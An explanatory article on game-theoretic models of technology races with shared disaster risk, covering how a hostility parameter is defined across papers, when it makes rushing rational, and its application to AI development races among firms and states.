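# Competitive hostility and deployment risk in game-theoretic models of technology races

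## What is a technology race with deployment risk?

A technology race with deployment risk is a competition to be first with a powerful technology, in which using the technology too early may cause a disaster that harms every competitor. The competitors want to beat one another, but they all want to avoid the disaster. Economists and political scientists study such races with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Most of the models date from the 2010s or later. The recent ones are mostly about artificial intelligence, though the same mathematics would apply to a new weapon or an engineered organism. A recurring quantity in these models is hostility, which measures how bad it is for a competitor if a rival wins without causing a disaster.

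### Two firms and one disaster

Suppose two firms, A and B, have each built an early version of the same technology. The first to deploy it (put it to use in the market) will earn $100 million, and the second $40 million. Another year of testing would make the technology safe. A firm that skips the year is certain to be first if its rival tests, but each untested deployment has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster that leaves both firms with nothing. If the firms make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first.

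In game theory, A and B are called players, and the numbers 100, 40 and 0 are payoffs, which express how good each outcome is for a player. Because the outcome is uncertain, a player compares its options by expected utility, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If one firm deploys at once and its rival tests, the first firm has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 = 90 and the rival has 0.9 × 40 = 36. The table lists A's expected utility first.

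| | B tests | B deploys at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 70, 70 (no risk) | 36, 90 (10% risk of disaster) |
| **A deploys at once** | 90, 36 (10% risk of disaster) | 56.7, 56.7 (19% risk of disaster) |

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest expected utility, given what the other player does. Deploying at once is A's best response whether B tests (90 against 70) or also deploys at once (56.7 against 36). B faces the same payoffs, so both firms skip the tests. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only its own choice. Each firm ends up with 56.7 and a 19 percent risk of disaster, although each would have had 70 and no risk if both had tested.

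Both firms want to avoid disaster. A firm with no rival would run the tests, because it would earn the 100 either way and skipping them would only add a risk of disaster. When two firms compete and A stops testing while B continues, A's chance of being first rises from a half to certainty, which raises A's expected payoff by 30 and lowers B's by 30. The added risk of disaster lowers A's expected payoff by 10 and B's by 4. A gains 20 overall, while the two firms together lose 14.

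The 4 that B loses to the added risk is an externality, a loss that one party's choice imposes on another. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls it the hazard externality, because a competitor gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Gan distinguishes it from the contest for the prize, which in this example is the 30 that merely changes hands. That contest is enough to make A rush, since A would still be 16 ahead even if it had to compensate B for the extra danger. If second place were worth 90 instead of 40, both firms would test, which is why hostility matters so much in these models.

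The players in these models may be firms, teams or states. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms and note that the model may also apply to nations. An influential 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues has teams, and *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), has states. Winning might mean profit for a firm and military or political advantage for a state, but the mathematics is mostly the same. Other assumptions matter more, such as whose carelessness can cause a disaster. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's can, whereas in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, by Polborn (2025), the least careful player sets the risk for everyone.

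### The safety-performance trade-off

The two firms had to choose between testing and being first. Their choice is an example of the safety-performance trade-off, in which precautions reduce both the chance of disaster and the chance of winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that this trade-off gives each competitor a reason to cut safety in order to win, and that each cut encourages the others to do the same.

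Besides taking time, a precaution can make a technology harder to use when it is needed. President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that a breakdown in communications could not delay the response. He knew that this made an unintended nuclear war more likely. Stafford and colleagues give this example and see the same conflict between safety and readiness in the decision whether to fit warheads with locks that open only with a secret code.

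Their model represents the trade-off as a choice between versions of the technology. A player's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3. At level 2, it can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. As the player learns, the version that was previously the most powerful it could build becomes the one it understands well. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. Waiting is therefore valuable if the rival does not win in the meantime.

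Polborn describes restraint as a public good, because every player benefits from a lower risk of catastrophe. People undersupply ordinary public goods, such as clean air, because each would rather that somebody else provide them. Players in a technology race have a further reason to undersupply restraint, because exercising it makes it easier for their rivals to win.

The design that gives the greatest competitive advantage may sometimes be the safer one in certain respects. Stafford and colleagues claim only that serious conflicts between advantage and shared safety are common enough to be worth studying.

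### Developing too fast and deploying too early

A racer can develop a given capability sooner by spending more on research or skipping steps, or it can deploy what it already has before it understands the risks. Everyday talk of "racing" covers both, but the models usually focus on one.

*To regulate or not* (2019) presents a simple model of a race with a fixed number of development steps. Players who follow safety procedures give up some of their payoff and move at normal speed, while players who ignore the procedures give up nothing and move faster. The risk falls only on the player who ignored them, so the model has no shared disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* also ties the danger to development, but the danger threatens both firms. Each firm advances its technology at a steady speed until it stops, and it cannot restart. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm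 is still advancing. Once both have stopped, they keep earning from what they have built, with no further risk.

Stafford and colleagues, by contrast, model early deployment. In each period, a state has a fixed chance of moving up a level of knowledge, so it cannot choose how fast it learns. It decides only whether to deploy and which version.

The models measure danger with a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time (or of progress), given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to a chance of about 11 percent over a year. Gan separates two sources of hazard, which a pause affects differently. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, and it accumulates month by month. Step hazard is the danger of building a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it accumulates with each gain in capability. A pause in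 development ends the step hazard at once, but the state hazard continues and falls only as safety research makes progress.

Going slower is therefore not always safer. A slower developer knows more by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to the danger at that level. If nobody learns anything useful about safety in the extra time, and the danger comes from having the system in use, delay only adds exposure. The second model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes a version of this effect. The hazard depends on how far the more advanced firm's capability is above a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed speed. Firms that pause above the threshold remain in danger until it rises to their level.

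### What the patent-race models left out

Economists have modelled races between innovators since the 1970s, usually with patents as the example. In these models, the first firm to make the discovery wins the prize, and the others get little or nothing for the research they paid for.

Early researchers studied how competition affects the speed of research. In the model of Loury (1979), *Market Structure and Innovation*, a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of making the discovery, so nobody can pull ahead and everyone competes hard until somebody succeeds. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition in research increases innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society. They also concluded that a market may produce research that is too fast and takes too little risk. By risk they meant a firm's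 chance of losing its own money on an uncertain research project, which differs from how the newer literature uses the word.

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) let firms accumulate experience, so that one could be ahead. Suppose two firms each have a chance of discovery that grows with the time they have spent on research, and one started slightly earlier. The prize is large enough to make research profitable for one firm but not for two. If both keep going, the early starter is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. From then on it will never quit, so the follower will have to. The follower can foresee this at the beginning and drops out at once, so any head start, however small, is enough to pre-empt it.

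The result depends on the follower being unable to overtake the leader. When Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues split the research into two stages, a lucky follower could finish the preliminary invention first and leapfrog the leader, and for some costs and probabilities the follower stayed in the race. A delay in seeing what the rival is doing had a similar effect, because the follower could catch up before the leader noticed.

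Two papers by Christopher Harris and John Vickers examine how competitors behave during a race. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985) showed that the eventual winner often acts exactly as if it had no rival. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), where progress depends partly on luck, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes.

Patent-race models explain effort, pre-emption and why laggards get discouraged, but they don't include a shared disaster. Adding one changes the players' incentives as well as the size of their losses. Abandoning a patent race saves a firm's research budget and ends its exposure to harm, but a firm that abandons a race with deployment risk is still exposed to whatever the leader does next. Stafford and colleagues point out that a player may also deploy a risky technology early to end the race before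 its rival does something more dangerous, a motive that patent races lack. The outcome to be explained is different too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh seek to explain how far firms take the technology before they stop.

### The atmosphere in 1942

The best-known historical case comes from the building of the atomic bomb. In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists was meeting in Berkeley when one of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of a nuclear explosion might set off fusion in the nitrogen of the air. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who was in the group, gave this account to Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. The Americans believed that Germany was working on the same weapon, so they were competing for a decisive prize while they still had to calculate whether the bomb could cause a disaster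 for everyone on earth.

Polborn quotes Compton's reaction from his memoir: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Compton's later position was less absolute. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces part of a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, which says he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been greater than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work continued.

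The three-in-a-million figure rests on weak evidence. Philip Ball notes in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* that many of Buck's quotations from Compton repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word, which raises the question of how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought Buck had misunderstood Compton completely. He wrote that there had never been a probability to calculate because ignition was "simply impossible". A 1946 report by three Manhattan Project scientists found that a heated region of air would always lose energy faster than fusion could supply it.

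Bethe was right about the physics, but Compton had to decide what to do before he could be sure of that, and part of the danger was that the calculation might be wrong. Polborn illustrates this kind of error with an early hydrogen bomb test, which released two and a half times the predicted energy because the designers had assumed one isotope in the fuel was nearly inert.

Whatever Compton actually said, both positions can be expressed as payoffs. If losing the war is worth 0 and the end of the world −1, Compton's first reaction gives victory a value of exactly zero, as Polborn observes, because no improvement in the chance of winning would justify any added risk of extinction. Accepting a risk of up to three in a million gives victory a small positive value. If the bomb would have turned certain defeat into certain victory, that limit implies that defeat is about three millionths as bad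 as the end of the world.

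## How do the models put a number on hostility?

Compton's supposed limit of three in a million weighs a rival's victory against a disaster, and most models that include hostility do the same. Hostility, written e, places a rival's safe victory on a scale where 0 is as good as winning and 1 is as bad as disaster. Many papers call it enmity. For the two firms in the earlier example, coming second instead of first costs 60 and a disaster costs 100, so e is 60/100, or 0.6. In general,

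e = (value of winning − value of losing) / (value of winning − value of disaster),

where winning and losing both mean that no disaster happens.

### Converting between papers

In *Racing to the Precipice*, an early version of their 2016 article, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) give a team a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Stafford and colleagues use 0, −e and −1 for the same three outcomes. Each of their payoffs is Armstrong and colleagues' payoff minus 1. Subtracting the same amount from every outcome does not change which option has the highest expected utility, so the two papers describe the same preferences. Stafford and colleagues also need a payoff for a race that never ends because both states wait forever, and they place it between winning and losing.

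Polborn values the prize for winning at p, losing at 0 and disaster at −1. Losing is then p worse than winning, and disaster is p + 1 worse, so e, the ratio of the two, is p/(1 + p). If p = 1, the payoffs are 1, 0 and −1. Adding 1 to each and then halving the results gives 1, 0.5 and 0, which are Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs with e = 0.5.

| | Winning safely | Rival wins safely | Disaster | Hostility |
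|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | 1 | 1 − e | 0 | e |
| Stafford and colleagues | 0 | −e | −1 | e |
| Polborn | p | 0 | −1 | p/(1 + p) |
| The two firms | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0.6 |

Like Compton's supposed limit, e can be read as the largest chance of disaster that a player would accept to avoid certain defeat. On Armstrong and colleagues' scale, a gamble that ends in disaster with probability e and otherwise in victory is worth 1 − e, the same as losing.

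At p = 1, that gamble offers equal chances of the prize and catastrophe. Polborn compares it to Russian roulette and thinks that almost everyone would refuse it, whatever the prize. If that is right, e is below 0.5 for almost everyone when disaster means death. Polborn's example uses p = 0.1, or an e of about 0.09. Armstrong and colleagues draw their graphs for e = 0.5 and e = 1, and Stafford and colleagues draw two of theirs for e = 0.3 and e = 0.6. By Polborn's standard, the players in both of Armstrong and colleagues' cases are unusually reckless, unless the disaster is less severe than death.

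### Where hostility comes from

A player's feelings about its rival are only one of the things that can change the three inputs to the formula for e. In the example of the two firms, e starts at 0.6. If A resents B so much that it would pay $10 million not to see B win, second place is worth only $30 million to A, and A's e rises to 0.7. If A has no such feelings but first place is worth $200 million instead of $100 million, e rises to 0.8. It also rises to 0.8 if first place is still worth $100 million but A expects B to use its victory to take $20 million of A's other business. Dislike, the size of the prize and fear of what the rival would do with victory can all raise e, so nobody can tell from e alone how much each contributed.

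The value of e also depends on how severe a disaster would be. If a disaster would also leave each firm owing $200 million in damages, e falls from 0.6 to 60/300, or 0.2, even though B winning is worth the same to A as before.

"Enmity" is a slightly misleading name because, as Stafford and colleagues acknowledge, the parameter equally measures how desperate the players are to win. They think the United Kingdom would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with a new American weapon, whereas Russia might. The two governments would expect different things from an American lead.

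Two firms with no ill will toward each other can still have a high e. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) between firms with purely commercial motives. In a market worth V, the follower gets a share S and the leader gets 1 − S, while a catastrophe costs D. According to the paper, S is likely to be close to zero because the winner takes nearly everything. If S is zero, and ignoring the cost of the investment, e = V/(V + D), which is Polborn's formula with a prize of V/D.

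Even for a firm with no feelings about its rival, e then depends heavily on how much of the disaster the firm counts as its own loss. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster ends both firms' profits and has no other effect on them. In a winner-takes-all market, such a firm would get nothing if it lost and nothing after a disaster, so its e would be 1, the highest value Armstrong and colleagues allow. If it also counted harm from the disaster worth nine times the market's value, its e would be 0.1.

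A large enough market can also produce a race that looks hostile. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a critical market size above which firms race to AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value.

### Rivalry as lost profit

Other models have no winner and no finishing line, so they cannot define hostility as the cost of losing. They look instead at how much a rival's progress hurts a player while the race is going on. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm earns profit at each moment at the rate

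exp(aAᵢ − bAⱼ),

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ is its rival's. (Here exp is the exponential function, which has nothing to do with the e of hostility.) The coefficient a sets how much a firm gains from its own progress, and b sets how much it loses from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a is larger than b and that both are positive, so two firms that advance equally both earn more. With a = 2 and b = 1, values they use in their illustrations, an advance of 0.1 raises a firm's profit by about 22 percent. The same advance by its rival lowers the firm's profit by about 10 percent, and if both advance, each earns about 11 percent more.

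Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, use a simpler formula for two competing economies. Each has a security payoff of mᵢ − ψmⱼ, where mᵢ is its own AI capability, mⱼ is its opponent's, and ψ (psi) is which they call the rivalry coefficient. If ψ is 1, only the gap in capability matters. If ψ is below 1, both gain from equal progress, and if it is above 1, both lose from it. The formula has no term for disaster, so ψ cannot be converted into e.

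The parameters b and ψ need not have the same effects as e. Raising e lowers the loser's payoff without changing the payoffs for winning or disaster. A player then has more to gain by winning and less to protect if it is going to lose, both of which make a dangerous attempt to win more attractive. Raising b lowers a firm's profit whether or not the firm advances.

Suppose that the rival stands still and a firm can advance by 0.1 at once, but only by taking a one-time risk of disaster. With a = 2, its profit would rise by 22 percent if it avoided disaster, so it breaks even at a risk of about 18 percent. This break-even risk is the same for every value of b, because b reduces the profit the firm could gain and the profit it could lose in the same proportion. But if pausing would persuade the rival to pause too, a higher b makes the rival's restraint more valuable and pausing more attractive.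 In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher b can also make mutual restraint easier to sustain.

The rivalry coefficient ψ in Catalini and colleagues' formula has a similar limitation. It measures how much one side's progress harms the other, but it does not affect how fast either side wants to go, because one more unit of capability adds exactly one unit to an economy's payoff at any value of ψ. They argue that because ψ is positive, an economy that pauses for safety loses relative security if its opponent keeps going, but an economy with ψ = 0 would give up just as much by pausing.

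### Decisiveness, the number of rivals and distrust

Three other features of a race are easy to confuse with hostility. One is decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. The models set it in the contest success function, the formula that turns the players' performances into their chances of winning or shares of the prize. Polborn's version raises each player's strength to some power, then divides the result by the total for all players to get that player's chance of winning. If a player is 10 percent stronger than its only rival, increasing the power from 3 to 30 raises its chance of winning from about 57 percent to about 95 percent, but doesn't change how bad it is to lose.

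Hostility is hard to separate from the contest's sensitivity to corner-cutting by watching a race. A player's gain from cutting corners is the extra chance of winning multiplied by how much better winning is than losing, so strong hostility in an insensitive contest can produce the same behaviour as mild hostility in a sensitive one. Gan meets this problem when fitting a model to an assumed level of racing, which fixes only the product of the prize and the sensitivity, so Gan has to choose one of them separately.

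The word "rivalry" can be misleading. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh write that the upper limit on how far firms take the technology rises with rivalry, but the parameter they vary is the steepness of the contest, which is decisiveness. In another example in the same paper, a separate parameter sets how much a rival's progress erodes a firm's profits, and it has no effect on the limit.

The number of rivals affects how often a player should expect to lose, while e determines how bad each loss is. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* uses Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs to calculate the average payoff when each of n firms has a 1/n chance of winning. If e is 0.5 and disaster is impossible, a firm's expected payoff is 0.75 against one rival and 0.6 against four.

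Distrust is a belief about what a rival will do, while hostility is a preference between outcomes. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh define trust as a firm's belief that its rival is rational rather than a "crazy type" that never stops. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that a country that races because it expects its opponent to race may cause the opponent to start. This can happen without a change in either country's e.

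Work on enmity often blurs this distinction. Armstrong and colleagues list building trust among the ways to reduce enmity, and Stafford and colleagues move from "enmity" to "distrust between great powers" while discussing a single result. This is partly justified, because a player's belief that its rival would abuse a victory makes losing worse and so belongs in e. But a belief that the rival will cut corners during the race changes none of the player's payoffs, so the model has to represent it separately.

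### Is hostility fixed, equal and below 1?

Armstrong et al. and Stafford et al. both treat enmity, e, as a constant. This is harmless in a model where everyone chooses once. But the race in Stafford et al. can last for many periods, and e stays the same throughout, however much the states learn about the technology and each other. Armstrong et al. suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects. If so, hostility depends partly on what the players do, but no player in either model can change it.

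Both papers also give every player the same e. Armstrong and colleagues mention different levels of enmity between different teams as a possible refinement. Three teams that each view the other two differently would need six numbers, and a race between the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia would surely need more than one. Polborn does allow unequal prizes, so one player might have an e of 0.09 and another 0.5. A single unusually reckless player then has a large effect on the result.

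The last restriction is that e does not exceed 1. If it did, a player would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory. With e = 1.2, for example, the rival's safe victory would be worth −0.2 on Armstrong and colleagues' scale, and a disaster would be worth 0. A player that was going to lose would then gain by sabotaging the winner's precautions or causing the disaster itself. All these models start from the assumption that the players share an interest in avoiding disaster, which would no longer hold.

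Armstrong and colleagues accept that teams could hate each other enough to prefer disaster to a rival's victory, but put that case beyond the scope of their paper. Stafford and colleagues likewise call e < 1 an important scope condition, and illustrate it with two leaders who would each rather see the other dominate the world than see both countries annihilated in a nuclear war. Polborn's scale excludes the case because p/(1 + p) stays below 1 however large the prize is.

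The restriction is reasonable if disaster means annihilation, but it is harder to defend for the lesser disasters that the same papers cover. Stafford and colleagues include terrorists obtaining a weapon of mass destruction, and Polborn includes mass unemployment from the rapid spread of AI. A government that expected its rival's victory to end in conquest might prefer either of these to losing. A firm facing bankruptcy might likewise prefer an accident that shut down its whole industry for a year.

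## When does hostility make rushing the best choice?

A firm with any hostility would rather win than lose, but it may not want to win badly enough to risk a disaster. A very small game is enough to find the point where it does. Two equally capable firms each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between staying safe and rushing. A safe winner never causes a disaster, while a winner that rushed causes one with probability d. As in the earlier example, equal choices give each firm an even chance of winning, and a firm that rushes alone always wins. (Real firms can also give up a little safety or a lot, which this game ignores.)

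### The line at e = 2d

The table gives firm A's expected payoffs on Armstrong and colleagues' scale, where a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. The numbers are for d = 0.2.

| A | B | A's expected payoff | e = 0.3 | e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1 − e/2 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Rushes | Safe | 1 − d | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Safe | Rushes | (1 − d)(1 − e) | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Rushes | Rushes | (1 − d)(1 − e/2) | 0.68 | 0.56 |

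If B rushes and A stays safe, B wins for certain and the risk of disaster is d. If A rushes too, the risk is still d, because whichever firm wins will have rushed, but A now has an even chance of winning. Rushing adds no danger, so it is A's best reply to a rushing B whenever e is above 0.

If B stays safe, the only danger comes from A rushing. Rushing raises A's chance of winning from one half to certainty, which is worth e/2, but it also brings a risk d of losing everything. A therefore rushes only if e/2 > d, or e > 2d. With d = 0.2, the threshold is e = 0.4.

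At e = 0.6, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Rushing is better whatever the rival does, so both rush and get 0.56 each, although each would get 0.70 if both stayed safe. At e = 0.3, rushing is the best reply only to a firm that rushes, so both staying safe and both rushing are Nash equilibria. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each firm will stay safe if it is sure enough that the other will. In this case, e alone does not determine whether the overall disaster risk is zero or 20 percent.

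Hostility still matters below the line, because it raises the confidence that each firm needs. If A thinks B will stay safe with probability q, A does better to stay safe when

q > (1 − d)e / (d(2 − e)).

With d = 0.2, the figure is 21 percent at e = 0.1, 71 percent at e = 0.3 and 97 percent at e = 0.39, so rushing is almost as hard to escape in an assurance game just below the threshold as it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

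The result that rushing is always the best reply to a rusher depends on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In the earlier two-firm example, each untested deployment carried its own risk. A firm that joins a rush there adds to the danger, and joining is the better choice only if e is above 2d/(1 + d), which is 0.33 when d = 0.2. So at e = 0.3, neither firm would rush, even if its rival did.

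### RAND's model of two countries

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) arrive at the same line without mentioning hostility. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline programme or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk, and exactly one of them develops AGI first. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B, the benefit of adopting what the first has built. If either country accelerates, both lose c. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half.

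Accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain from this exceeds the cost:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If the gain is smaller than the cost, the countries are in an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. If the rival accelerates, accelerating is always better, because the country incurs c either way. If x = 0, A − B = e and c = d, the condition becomes e > 2d.

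A careful country's chance of beating an accelerating one, x, can matter as much as the size of the prize. With A − B = 0.6 and c = 0.2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma only if x is below 1/6. If precautions slow a country only slightly, even a large prize may not justify dropping them.

Hostility in the model is the gap in payoff between coming first and second, which comes from things like markets, influence over standards and military leverage. It does not include ill will. The expected loss c is the probability of a disaster multiplied by its severity, so a value of 0.2 could mean a 20 percent chance of losing 1 or a 2 percent chance of losing 10.

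In the repeated version, AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p, and the countries collect interim returns from lesser advances. Each gets C if both follow the baseline and D if both accelerate, and a country that accelerates alone gets F. If the countries must choose one course and keep to it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

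Abraham and colleagues list a high p among the conditions that make cooperation easier, because interim returns then count for more. But a high p helps only if C is larger than F. If a country earns more in the meantime by accelerating alone, which seems at least as likely, a long wait makes cooperation harder to sustain.

Restraint has better prospects if the countries can respond to each other. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both follow the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If the interim returns are all zero, the condition for restraint reduces to

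c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

Cheating benefits a country only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts. Otherwise, the cheater has started a dangerous race in which it has no advantage. With A − B = 0.6, c = 0.2 and x = 0, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if they choose only once. If they choose repeatedly, they can sustain restraint as long as AGI has less than a two-thirds chance of arriving in any one round. Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium, however, and the threat of a race deters cheating only if each country can detect the other's acceleration in time.

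### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many commentators describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, applies the label to military AI, where each country accelerates "to avoid falling victim to the other". In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework for limiting the speed of AI development. They said competition prevented any company from slowing down alone. A Chinese report based on an Axios story, 凤凰网科技's *美媒：想慢但又怕被对手超越，美国AI公司陷入“囚徒困境”* (2026), called this situation a classic prisoner's dilemma.

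These descriptions fit an assurance game equally well. In both games, a player that is careful alone gets the worst result, and everyone prefers joint restraint to a joint rush. The games differ in what a company would do if it knew that the others had slowed down. We can't infer that from a company's refusal to slow down first, or from the fact that every company is going fast. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The cities are racing, even though it may not be in their interest.

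Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), compare global AI competition to a stag hunt, or assurance game, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a rabbit alone. A philosophy teacher's 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out when this comparison holds for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It assumes that winning is as good as losing is bad, and that nothing changes if nobody builds superintelligence. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a country that builds alone breaks even at a 10 percent risk of disaster, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. The corresponding e is 0.2, so the line is again e = 2d.

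In the next table, a safe win is worth 1 and a rival's safe win is worth −1. The last column shows how confident a player must be in a rival's restraint if rushing carries a 20 percent risk.

| Value of disaster | e | Risk above which rushing against a careful rival does not pay | Confidence needed at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 50% | None is enough (prisoner's dilemma) |
| −3 | 0.5 | 25% | None is enough (prisoner's dilemma) |
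| −9 | 0.2 | 10% | 44% |
| −99 | 0.02 | 1% | 4% |

The essay is a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that no agreement could hold unless the risk of disaster was "well north of 50%". As the first row shows, this is true only if a rival's victory is as bad as the disaster itself. That may be right for a government that expects a rival's superintelligence to destroy everything it values. A reader of the essay argued instead from the value of winning, which a leader might see as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever.

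Ash's other argument, that a country could build the technology in secret and leave its rival no chance to retaliate, is harder to answer. The essay accepts that "the hard part is verification and assurance". It mentions that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both run AI companies, have put the risk of disaster at 10 percent or more, and concludes that by the companies' own estimates cooperation with China should be possible. If disaster is worth −9, a risk of 11 percent does produce an assurance game, but each side would have to be 90 percent sure that the other would cooperate, which suggests that verification and assurance can be very hard.

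Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest alone could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. They present the possibility that C exceeds 1 as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues, but the older model already allowed for disasters that severe. Adding C to every payoff and dividing by 1 + C gives the older model's payoffs, with e = W/(1 + C), which shrinks as C grows. The more important change is that a state can only race or pause, with nothing in between.

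In one of their cases, losing is worth nothing (W = 1), racing carries a 15 percent risk, and a state that races alone against an equal wins about 82 percent of the time. Their formulas imply that both states race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races, because a state that pauses still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and its victory would be safe. These limits on C correspond to e of about 0.39 and 0.10.

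In an essay about their paper, *The Selfish Moratorium*, the researchers say the prisoner's dilemma argument tacitly assumes that losing control of superintelligence would be less bad than supremacy would be good. Under the paper's own formulas, however, states will still race even if a catastrophe is one and a half times as bad as victory is good. The 15 percent figure for d is also debatable, because it comes from surveys about the whole transition to superintelligence, and d should include only the risk that a pause would remove.

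Roussel and colleagues also find that technological uncertainty favours a moratorium, and they interpret this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas, one of the two states always wins. More uncertainty only makes the result depend less on capability and speed, which makes the contest less decisive. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two limits on C to about 0.8 and 2.2.

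Their evidence that governments are moving towards a moratorium consists of open letters, polls and official actions since 2023, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety. President Trump rescinded that order as one of his first acts in office, as Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. The evidence also concerns only fear of disaster, so if governments have come to value winning more over the same years, e may not have fallen at all. *The Selfish Moratorium* acknowledges that investment and official rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect racing to do them more good than harm.

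The value of winning and the risk of disaster may be connected. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would also raise the risk of war between great powers. A bigger prize would then increase both e and d, so it might not make rushing the best choice. Abraham and colleagues note that their model leaves out this kind of dependence. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and finds that adding cumulative existential risk could make cooperation possible.

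The models also differ on what happens if everyone holds back. In the two-firm game, somebody still wins safely, and a careful firm is tempted to rush because it has an even chance of losing. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, nobody builds superintelligence if both sides hold back, and that outcome is worth zero however bad losing would be. Making losing worse therefore doesn't make it more tempting to rush against a careful rival, but it does mean that each side needs more confidence that the other will hold back.

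wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, rejects the zero, arguing that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and that a pause would probably end investment in AI for a long time. In the example with d = 0.2 and e = 0.3, if mutual restraint is worth less than 0.68 because nobody ever gets the prize, both firms prefer a joint rush to a joint pause, and an agreement to stop would leave both worse off. The case for a moratorium therefore depends partly on whether a pause can end. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company should pause alone and resume training if the others do not follow.

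## How much safety do rivals give up as hostility rises?

Unlike the two-firm game, Armstrong and colleagues' model lets each team choose any level of safety, so it gives how much safety teams choose at each level of hostility. That amount depends heavily on what the teams know about each other's strength.

### Capability minus safety

There are n teams. Each team's capability is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and m. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner then deploys the technology, which works safely with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. As before, a team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

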